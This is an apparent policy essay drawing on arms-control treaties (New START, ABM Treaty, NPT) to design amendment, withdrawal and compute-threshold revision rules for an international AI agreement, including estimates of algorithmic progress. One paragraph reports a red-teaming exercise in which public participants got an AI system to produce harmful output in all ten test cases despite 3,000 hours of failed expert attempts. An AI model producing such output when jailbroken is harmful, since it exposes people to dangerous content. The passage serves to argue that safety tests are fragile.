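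Some of this work is very detailed. When Russian inspectors viewed the warheads on an American Trident II missile, the United States put a cover over its front. Under a 2014 agreement, the Americans had to measure the cover's position twice in front of the inspectors, and the average had to be within three centimetres of an agreed figure. An AI agreement would probably produce similar arguments about what inspectors may see inside a data centre, and a small standing body is a sensible place to settle them.

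A commission depends on the two governments' willingness to meet, however. New START's commission was normally supposed to meet at least twice a year, but according to Wasil and colleagues, it last met in October 2021, more than a year before Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

### Where a full amendment began

Under New START, the commission could not make changes that affected "substantive rights or obligations" on its own. The US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, in *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), explained that the parties could negotiate an amendment in the commission, but that it would then need the Senate's consent, just as the treaty had. The Senate gives its consent by a two-thirds vote.

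Amendments to the ABM Treaty also had to be ratified, even uncontroversial ones. The treaty originally allowed each side two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. In July 1974 the two governments signed a protocol that cut this to one. The Soviet Union already had its site around Moscow, and the United States was building its own in North Dakota, so neither gave up anything it had built. Even so, the protocol entered into force only in May 1976, almost 23 months after it was signed. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a compute threshold that took as long to ratify would be about eight times too high when it took effect.

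A commission on the New START model could therefore agree on how to count training computation or which sensors to install in data centres, but it couldn't lower the threshold. Drafters could get around this by putting several thresholds in the original treaty, say $10^{25}$, $3 \times 10^{24}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, and letting the commission decide when to move from one to the next. The Senate would approve all three with the treaty, so later reductions wouldn't need another 67 Senate votes. Either government could still refuse to move to a lower threshold.

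When a treaty commission goes beyond technical details, its agreements can stall, as the Standing Consultative Commission's most ambitious ones did. In the 1990s both sides wanted defences against shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty didn't limit these defences, but an interceptor fast enough to do this might also stop some long-range missiles. According to the Acronym Institute, the commissioners signed two agreed statements in September 1997, one on slower interceptors and one on faster ones. The Clinton administration promised to submit them to the Senate but never did.

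According to *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Russian parliament decided in 2000 that START II, a separate treaty on deeper cuts in warheads, could take effect only if the United States ratified the 1997 agreements. START II never took effect. A dispute over the speed of interceptors thus helped to block a major reduction in nuclear weapons, much as the dispute over troops in Moldova blocked the treaty on conventional forces.

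### A technology that didn't exist at signing

The negotiators of the ABM Treaty knew that missile defences might eventually use something other than interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, most obviously lasers. They dealt with this in Agreed Statement D, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). If either side created systems "based on other physical principles" that could replace those components, specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion" in the commission and then to agreement under the amendment article.

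That procedure depended on both sides reading the rest of the treaty in the same way. In 1983 President Reagan announced a large research programme on missile defence, which later included space-based lasers. Article V banned developing or testing space-based systems. In October 1985 his administration announced that this ban covered only the kinds of technology known in 1972, so the United States could test space-based lasers but not deploy them.

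The argument for this reading relied on Article II, which describes a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The State Department's legal adviser argued that if the treaty already covered every future technology, the parties wouldn't have needed Agreed Statement D. Defenders of the traditional reading, including the chief American negotiator, replied that Article II defines a system by its purpose of countering strategic missiles, and that "currently" only introduces examples. In their view, Agreed Statement D only prevented either side from deploying a new technology at its permitted fixed sites on land. The traditional reading seems to me to fit the plain language better, since "currently" would be an odd word to use for a permanent list.

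The dispute never reached an international court. The administration considered the broader reading correct but said it would keep its programme within the traditional one for the time being. Congress then refused to fund tests that would violate the traditional reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. American domestic politics shaped this outcome more than the treaty's own procedures did.

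An AI agreement could avoid part of the problem by setting a default rule for new technologies that applies until the parties agree how to treat them. Suppose it limits training in data centres, and a developer finds a way to build an equally capable model by combining many small models trained separately. The treaty could ban the new method above a stated scale until the commission agrees how to count it, so the side that wanted to use the method would have to seek agreement. New START, by contrast, generally allowed modernisation, and a party worried about "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" could only raise the question in the commission. Russia accepted that the treaty covered its Avangard hypersonic glider, since it flew on an existing type of missile, and showed it to American inspectors in 2019. But it maintained that its nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile fell outside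 the treaty.

By the late 1990s the United States wanted to build a defence of its whole territory, which the ABM Treaty banned. It asked Russia to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect on 13 June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. He argued that the treaty stopped the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. On 14 June Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, but a few weeks earlier it had signed another treaty with the United States to reduce warheads. The withdrawal didn't immediately end cooperation, though Russia later cited it as a reason for developing new weapons.

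### Fixed terms and the end of New START

The ABM Treaty had no end date, but the parties reviewed it together every five years. START I and New START had fixed terms. START I expired in December 2009, after 15 years. Its replacement, New START, entered into force 14 months later, on 5 February 2011. During the gap, neither side could inspect the other's strategic forces under a treaty.

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. It ran for ten years, and the parties could extend it once, for up to five more. They did so on 3 February 2021, two days before it was due to expire. The Trump administration had wanted a broader agreement that included China, and President Biden had been in office for only two weeks when the extension took effect. He didn't need another Senate vote because the treaty already provided for an extension.

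The treaty came close to expiring partly because its term, ten years from entry into force, happened to end 16 days after an American inauguration. The drafters of an AI agreement could choose an expiry date in the middle of a presidential term, which would give a new administration time to form a view. They could also make an extension as easy as it was here by having both legislatures approve the possibility in advance.

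The longer term didn't keep the treaty working. Both sides had paused inspections because of COVID-19. In August 2022 Russia formally barred American inspectors, and in January 2023 the State Department found that Russia was not complying with the treaty. The next month President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. New START had no clause allowing suspension, so the United States called the move legally invalid. It also withheld its own data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas in response. Wasil and colleagues report that both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but without inspections and data exchanges neither could verify the other's compliance as well as before.

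In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The two governments didn't turn the offer into a binding agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the parties couldn't renew it because they had already used the only extension it allowed. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead, but no replacement was in force when the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference opened that April.

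Expiry ends a treaty's limits and its inspections on the same day, which seems unwise for AI. Even if the two governments no longer accept a compute threshold, each still has good reason to want to know what the other is training. An AI agreement could keep inspections and data exchanges going for a year after the limit lapses. That wouldn't have helped with New START, because Russia had stopped cooperating while the treaty was still in force, but it might help where a limit lapses only because talks have run out of time.

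### How a party leaves

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must describe the events, but the other side can't reject the explanation, so in practice the clause requires a government to give reasons and wait before leaving. Several of the terms below appear in Finke's survey of comparable agreements.

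| Treaty | Duration | Notice of withdrawal | Must it give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a party gives notice | Two years | No |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then made indefinite | Three months | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Yes |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | Yes |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Yes |
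| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with one extension | Three months | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months | Yes |

These periods are fairly short compared with those in other treaties. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed notice periods in 86 international agreements. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement and reports that this would fall at the 28th percentile of that sample. About seven in ten of the agreements therefore required at least four months' notice, while New START and the NPT required less. The ranking shows what governments have accepted, but not which length works best.

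North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded to inspect two suspect sites, and suspended the notice that June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice the treaty requires. Many governments still don't accept that the withdrawal was valid, but this didn't prevent North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

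Drafters can easily prevent that trick by stating that a suspended notice lapses and that a new notice starts the full period again. It is harder to deal with what a state acquired while it was a member. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and built up much of its nuclear programme as a party. If a state left an AI agreement after receiving chips or technical help under it, the other members would want back what they had provided, but they could hardly recover knowledge.

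### Whether an easy exit helps

The usual argument for withdrawal clauses is that they make a treaty safer to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises one reason as insurance, since a state can leave if others do or if conditions change. The other, which draws on Koremenos and Nau, is that a long notice period protects a state against a partner that quits suddenly to gain an advantage. Insurance seems particularly valuable for AI, because neither government could know at signing how useful or dangerous the technology would be five years later.

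The opposing argument is that a right to leave lets a party demand concessions for staying. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal led to negotiations, and in 1994 the United States promised it fuel oil and help in obtaining two nuclear reactors. The United States also benefited, because North Korea froze its plutonium production for about eight years in return. But other governments saw that giving notice could win concessions.

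A threat to leave also has to be believable, and this depends on more than the exit clause. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI agreement is worth 10 to each of two states, and the state that is ahead would get 4 without it. A threat to leave would be a bluff, even if it could go tomorrow. Now suppose that its developers make a breakthrough, so that it would get 12 without the agreement while its rival would get only 1. The threat is now real. The rival could give it something worth 3, perhaps access to a market, and both would still be better off than without the agreement, with 13 and 7. If the treaty had no exit clause, the leading state would probably still demand something, because nobody could force it to comply. (The bargain works only if the concession comes from outside the treaty. A looser limit on training would reduce what the agreement was worth to both.)

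The ABM Treaty gives some support to this view. The American delegation stated in 1972 that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years would be "a basis for withdrawal". Five years later no such agreement was in force. But at the first review, in autumn 1977, the two sides agreed that the treaty had worked well and needed no amendment, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States stayed for another quarter of a century, presumably because staying still suited it. Russia could have left New START on three months' notice, but it chose instead to suspend its participation, a step that the treaty didn't provide for and that was easier to reverse.

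Making exit difficult doesn't reliably keep a determined state in. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. The other navies did at least know in advance that the limits would end.

A state that leaves a two-party treaty also faces a natural penalty, because it frees its only rival from the treaty's limits. A state that leaves an agreement with 90 parties may still benefit from the restraint of the other 89. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) finds that low exit costs are more likely in multilateral agreements than in bilateral ones, which may be related. The penalty is strong while the two sides are about equal, but weak if one of them expects to win an unrestricted race.

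A right to leave an AI agreement seems worth including, since the leading states probably wouldn't sign without one and could break the agreement anyway. The length of notice matters more. Suppose one side secretly prepares to resume large training runs and could start at once, while the other would need six months to get its data centres ready. Three months' notice would give the first side a three-month lead, so the notice period should be at least as long as the slower side needs to restart. Inspections should continue throughout this period, because otherwise the departing state could begin training on the day it gave notice. A longer period would protect better against surprise, but would hold both sides back for longer if a third country were catching up.

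## How drafted AI agreements handle revision

Some drafts of AI agreements set nearly identical limits but have very different rules for changing them. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty bans training above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the same figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be made safe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares most of its articles with the MIRI agreement. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review such proposals and recommend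 what a treaty should contain, but do not draft its clauses.

The last column of the table gives the closest match among Bélanger and Morin's families. Under a Hard Veto, a change requires every party's consent, while under a Hard Majority it binds even the parties that refuse it.

| Proposal | What can change | Who decides, and by what vote | How soon | If nobody agrees | Nearest family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
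| Miotti | Both compute thresholds | All parties, with no voting rule; later an agency | Review at least once a year | Old thresholds stay | Hard Veto, by default |
| Scher and colleagues, thresholds | Thresholds and technical rules | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | At once in an emergency | Emergency change lapses after 30 days | Hard Veto for two states; the rest are bound |
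| Scher and colleagues, articles | Everything else | Consensus of the United States and China | As soon as both agree | Old text stays | Hard Veto for two states; the rest are bound |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, thresholds | Thresholds and technical rules | Majority of a 15-member council | At once in an emergency | Emergency change lapses after 30 days | Hard Majority |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, articles | Everything else | All parties | 90 days if the council recommends it and nobody objects | Old text stays | Hard Veto |
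| Scholefield and colleagues | The threshold and how to calculate it | AI safety institutes, with no voting rule | No timetable | Not addressed | Unclear |

### Reviews without a voting rule

Miotti's draft requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban threshold, and recognises that the threshold would have to fall over time. But it has no amendment article and doesn't specify the majority needed to adopt a new figure. The Vienna Convention's default rules would therefore apply, and any party could hold up a change.

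Article VI of Miotti's draft would let a future international agency adjust both thresholds, but the parties only promise to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. The nuclear-weapon states made a similar promise about disarmament in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Miotti's draft would enter into force after two ratifications, so its first yearly review could take place without the United States or China.

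Scholefield and colleagues would leave the threshold to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. These institutes have the right expertise, but the proposal doesn't say what happens if they disagree. China's place is also uncertain because, at the time of the review, it had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

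The proposal does have one feature that would make revision easier. A developer that exceeds its threshold must accept audits, and governments stop the model only if the institutes find the risk unacceptable. If the threshold were lowered, a leading state would therefore face some inspections and delay, but its most valuable products would remain legal unless they failed. The difficult decision would be whether a model passes its audit, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make tests of AI models reliable and comprehensive.

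### Two voting rules for nearly the same treaty

The MIRI agreement and the website draft both give the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, an emergency power to change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. For example, after a sudden advance in training methods, the Director-General could cut the limit from $10^{24}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP the same day, whereas the shipping rules take at least 16 months to change.

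The two texts differ on who can stop the cut. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, the Council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto it. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has a council of 15, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could bind every party even if the United States and China both voted against the cut.

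Neither text says whether the Director-General can reissue an emergency change when it lapses. If that is allowed, a new order every 30 days could keep a threshold low without the Council's approval. One Council member could end this with a veto under the MIRI text, while the website draft would require a majority.

The MIRI text is also unclear about ordinary changes. One article has the technical body "propose" them, while another lets it make the changes itself, subject to a veto. Drafters should settle which applies, because the choice determines whether a government can block a change by ignoring it or has to object openly.

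The website draft has the stricter rule for amending its articles. Under Article XIV, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, silence for 90 days counts as acceptance, but any party can reject the amendment. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for its schedules, the draft has no vote that could override a rejection.

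Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China can amend any article if they both agree. The other parties receive an explanation and can make suggestions. If there were 90 parties, an amendment would need the consent of two governments under the MIRI text and all 90 under the website draft. The commentary on the MIRI text says that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the Council's consensus. The article also doesn't mention ratification, and the US Senate would be unlikely to let a president rewrite a treaty without its consent.

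States that dislike an amendment would also find it hard to leave. Both texts require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it has left, other states could take "protective actions" against it, including military ones, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Miotti's draft requires only six months' notice and a statement of reasons.

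These exit terms might be enforceable against a small country, but nobody could force the United States or China to hand over its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and mention stronger mechanisms they left out of the draft, such as switches that let each government permanently shut off the other's chips. Such switches would make a council vote much harder to ignore, but they would also make a leading state less willing to join a treaty in which it could be outvoted.

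### What a consensus rule protects

In the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, any change to the thresholds needs the Council's consensus. They argue that this helps the agreement resist short-term pressure to relax the thresholds, which is true, but it also makes the thresholds harder to tighten. If the technical body proposes cutting the limit from $10^{24}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP and one of the two governments refuses, the limit stays at $10^{24}$. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models within that limit, so a government that wants a looser limit can effectively get one by blocking every cut.

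Two other parts of the agreement reduce this problem. It restricts research into better algorithms, which should slow the drift, although Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue anyway. It also requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve, in writing and on site, every training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Either side can block a run by withholding approval, so a government that couldn't get the ban threshold lowered could refuse every run in that range, which would in effect lower the limit to $10^{22}$.

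That protection doesn't cover runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP, which developers can do without permission. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year despite the research restrictions, then in a little over four years a run of that size would match a $10^{24}$ FLOP run today. Both governments would again have to agree to lower the $10^{22}$ figure. Refusing every run is also a crude way to tighten a limit, since the other government would probably refuse in return and harmless research would stop in both countries.

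Under the website draft, by contrast, a run in this range counts as approved if the draft's agency doesn't respond to the developer's report within 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes.

The commentary on the MIRI text also says that treaties that are hard to amend can be strengthened in other ways, and cites the review conferences of the nuclear and biological weapons treaties. This is weak support, since no nuclear review conference has agreed on an outcome since 2010. Both drafts provide for a review conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter. But the conference in their draft can only assess the agreement, so meeting more often wouldn't overcome a veto.

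A better way to protect a limit from being weakened would be to require more votes to loosen it than to tighten it. The website draft does this only in part. If all 15 members of its council vote, ten must agree (a two-thirds majority) to exempt an activity such as medical research from the ban, but only eight (a simple majority) to change the threshold for every developer, even to raise it, if the technical staff proposes the change.

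### Deciding when limits can be relaxed

A voting rule determines who can raise a limit, but not when raising it would be safe. Finke examines possible conditions for relaxing a cap on training computation under an agreement between China and the NATO countries. The cap would rise in small steps.

Finke judges the conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance: accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. An accurate condition is met only when the risks have been dealt with, even if companies have tried hard to satisfy it on paper. Sovereignty is how much control states keep over their own decisions. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. The ratings below are qualitative judgements.

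| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so limits end only if all parties agree | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date, with a vote on extension | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
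| Progress in safety research and social preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Each of these conditions has problems. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. If the limits could end only once certain states had joined the global project, any of those states could keep them in force by staying out. Progress in preparedness rates highest for accuracy, but nobody knows how to define sufficient progress. A panel of experts could decide, but governments might weigh unemployment against the risk of extinction differently from the panel, and would resent having to follow its judgement.

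Finke takes an example from Zou and colleagues that shows how misleading a precise test can be. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people beat all ten within five days. If a treaty had allowed higher limits once no tester could beat all ten, the system would have met the condition just before outsiders showed it wasn't safe.

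Finke therefore recommends starting with limits and writing the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This gives the parties time to learn, but it favours any party that wants the limits to end. Such a party could reject every proposed condition, then refuse the extension and let the agreement expire. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of signatories might be enough, which would help only if the reluctant party was outside the group. Finke also warns that developers would use the time before a fixed expiry date to prepare for larger training runs, and that the date would attract lobbying. Both warnings apply to the five-year term,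 and the recommendation has no procedure for tightening the cap during those five years.

Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to train a model at the limit and started building a data centre, a party that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. If no outside country could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, but the leading states would probably refuse to sign without one.

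### Thresholds and treaties already in law

The European Union already has a procedure for revising a compute threshold. *Article 51* of the AI Act sets out when a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Commission must change that figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware.

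It does this through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Silence counts as consent. This is much like tacit acceptance in the shipping treaties, except that no single government can block the change or opt out.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. An easy procedure doesn't guarantee a timely revision, because someone still has to decide to start it and companies want predictable rules.

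The EU threshold might also need to move in the opposite direction from a treaty limit. If the threshold is meant to identify the few most advanced models, it has to rise as developers use more computation, whereas a limit meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability has to fall as algorithms improve. Drafters who copy Article 51 should therefore state the purpose of their threshold, since "the state of the art" could justify either raising or lowering it.

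The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to Scholefield and colleagues. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members. Under Article 28, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so the procedure is a Hard Veto. This does little harm here, because the convention sets general duties and has no compute threshold that could go out of date, but it would be a poor model for a treaty with such a threshold.

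### Montreal, Paris or no treaty yet

Scholefield and colleagues also review the debate about what kind of agreement to aim for. Maas and Villalobos favour a framework convention, which sets general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement under one such convention, the UN climate convention, and the Montreal Protocol under another. Maas and Villalobos argue that this approach would prevent a patchwork of separate AI treaties and let governments make firm commitments where they agree and vaguer ones where the science is uncertain. They recognise that such a convention could be too broad, so they want it to list the planned protocols from the start, with deadlines for negotiating them.

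Finke's case for having limits from the first stage counts against leaving them to a later protocol.

The case for Montreal's trade measures rests partly on a study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Trager and colleagues apply this to AI, proposing that an international organisation certify countries that enforce safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would put little pressure on the leading states unless they adopted the system themselves, but if they did, most other countries would have a strong reason to follow.

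Klein and Patrick doubt that governments can agree on any such treaty soon, as do Roberts and colleagues. They cite the rivalry between the leading powers, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and the slow pace of negotiation and ratification. They would instead strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and institutes, and Klein and Patrick expect non-binding agreements and declarations in the short term. Like the Paris Agreement, this approach lets governments start with what they already accept. Scholefield and colleagues take the objection seriously but still recommend a treaty, because the harm from advanced AI could be severe and would cross borders.

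Scher and colleagues describe a possible six-stage route from voluntary measures to a binding agreement. The United States and China would start with joint declarations, then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about large training runs. Negotiations on a ban would come in the third stage and the agreement in the fourth.

The two governments' announcements in September 2026 belong to the early part of that route. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

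## Working out how fast an AI limit must be revised

Any compute threshold in such an agreement would start to go out of date as soon as the parties set it. Drafters can estimate how fast. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a threshold left unchanged for $T$ years ends up $g^T$ times too high.

Suppose the imaginary treaty with 90 parties uses the thresholds that Scher and colleagues drafted, with a ban above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitoring above $10^{22}$. If $g$ is 6, the ban threshold should have fallen to about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ after one year. After three years it should be about $4.6 \times 10^{21}$, which is below the level at which monitoring starts.

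### Estimates of the rate

Researchers disagree widely about $g$. A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, put it at about 3. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), that paper used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked mainly at the first and largest stage of training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that improvements other than extra computation raise the capability of leading models each year by as much as a sixfold increase in training computation would. The paper places 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To measure the effect of computation, it compares models within each of three Llama families, because models in the same family share algorithms and data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the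 natural logarithm of training computation. The leading models also gained 0.297 units a year that extra computation didn't explain. Getting that gain from computation alone would require multiplying it by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 gives 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

MIRI identified the models that reached each capability level with the least computation between 2023 and 2025, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was 60. This is catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed to reproduce an existing capability. It is arguably the right measure for a treaty, which has to stop latecomers as well as leaders. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such estimates rest on a handful of models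 and have occasionally produced absurd results, such as a factor of 30,000 a year. Its own best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

A volunteer competition provides a more direct measurement. Participants train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on standard hardware, and since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a 33-fold improvement in roughly two years, or about sixfold a year. However, this rate comes from one small model that people were trying to speed up.

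### Adding up the delays

The table shows how many times too high a threshold becomes with $g$ at 3, 6 and 16.

| Time without an effective change | $g = 3$ | $g = 6$ | $g = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day objection period | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| One-year adjustment (six months' notice, then six months to take effect) | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| The same adjustment after just missing a yearly meeting | 9 | 36 | 256 |
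| Three-year review | 27 | 216 | 4,096 |
| Five-year review | 243 | 7,776 | About 1 million |

The third row matters because new evidence can arrive at any time of year. If experts report a jump in efficiency seven months before the yearly meeting, a party can still give six months' notice, and a lower limit can bind 13 months after the report. If they report it five months before, the proposal must wait until the next year's meeting, and the limit binds after 23 months. The average delay is 18 months, which makes the limit about 15 times too high at $g = 6$. Decisions at review conferences also take time to bind. If that took six months after a three-year review, the factor of 216 would rise to about 530.

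The parties can offset some of this by basing the limit on a forecast. If they know that a new limit will take a year to bind and will then last another year, they can choose the figure that will be right 18 months from now, halfway through its time in force. If $g$ is 6 and they guess it correctly, the limit will be about 2.4 times too strict at first and 2.4 times too loose at the end. Without the forecast, it would go from 6 times too loose to 36. But voting on a forecast gives a reluctant party more to dispute.

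Unmonitored runs will also come to match runs that are banned today. A run at $10^{22}$ FLOP, which nobody monitors, will match one of today's runs at $10^{24}$ after about 4.2 years if $g$ is 3, 2.6 years if it is 6 and 1.7 years if it is 16. At the middle rate, that happens about five months before the first three-year review. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring shrinks at the same rate. Their draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips or the equivalent unmonitored. At $g = 6$, a single chip could do what 16 do today after about a year and a half, if it had enough memory.

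### What the formula leaves out

Progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A discovery like that can suddenly make a limit outdated, even if the average rate is only a factor of 3.

An agreement might also slow progress by restricting research. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. It also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and a treaty can't make researchers forget a better method once it has been published.

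The cap on computation might slow algorithmic progress too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the rest seems to appear only when developers use more computation. In one of their comparisons, described by Epoch AI, switching from an older design to a transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP.

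If that pattern holds, a cap would keep the developers it restrains from discovering some future improvements. I wouldn't rely on the pattern when setting a limit, because the experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ FLOP, a millionth of the level banned in the example. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data.

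AI systems could instead raise $g$ by speeding up research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If algorithms alone improved at twice the usual pace, one year would bring two years' progress, and a $g$ of 6 would become 36.

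The formula doesn't include computation used after training, so a threshold may be too high even when $g$ is as expected. *The Closing Window* suggests that running a model for long enough to make it dangerous may take so much computation that only large, already monitored clusters could support it. That would help, but only if inspectors checked how operators ran models as well as how they trained them.

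### Voting on each cut

Under a discretionary system, the parties vote on each reduction separately. At $g = 6$, each time they reject a reduction and leave the limit unchanged for another year, it becomes six times looser in practice.

A leading state can block a cut by voting no if it has a veto, or dispute the evidence if it doesn't. After a year, a government that believed $g$ was 3 would propose lowering the ban to $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, while one that believed it was 16 would propose $6.3 \times 10^{22}$. These limits differ by a factor of five, and both governments could cite respectable research.

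Even a successful vote gives developers time to finish large training runs before the cut takes effect. A state that expects to lose can also announce before the vote that it will leave the agreement, hoping to frighten the others into a weaker limit.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a similar problem with AI chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules. If several governments must all approve a new rule, the government most willing to accept risk largely determines how strict the rule is. Majority voting would avoid that, but a majority could restrict a type of chip used mainly by one state. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

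### Tying the limit to a test

A capability trigger avoids the need to estimate $g$. The treaty might cut the limit to a tenth of its previous level whenever a model trained within the limit passes a certain test. That would deal with sudden jumps as well as gradual progress, provided the test worked.

The best-known candidate is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, records how long human experts need for each, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". If a treaty had used those tasks and set its trigger at 40 hours, nobody could have reliably determined whether a model had reached it.

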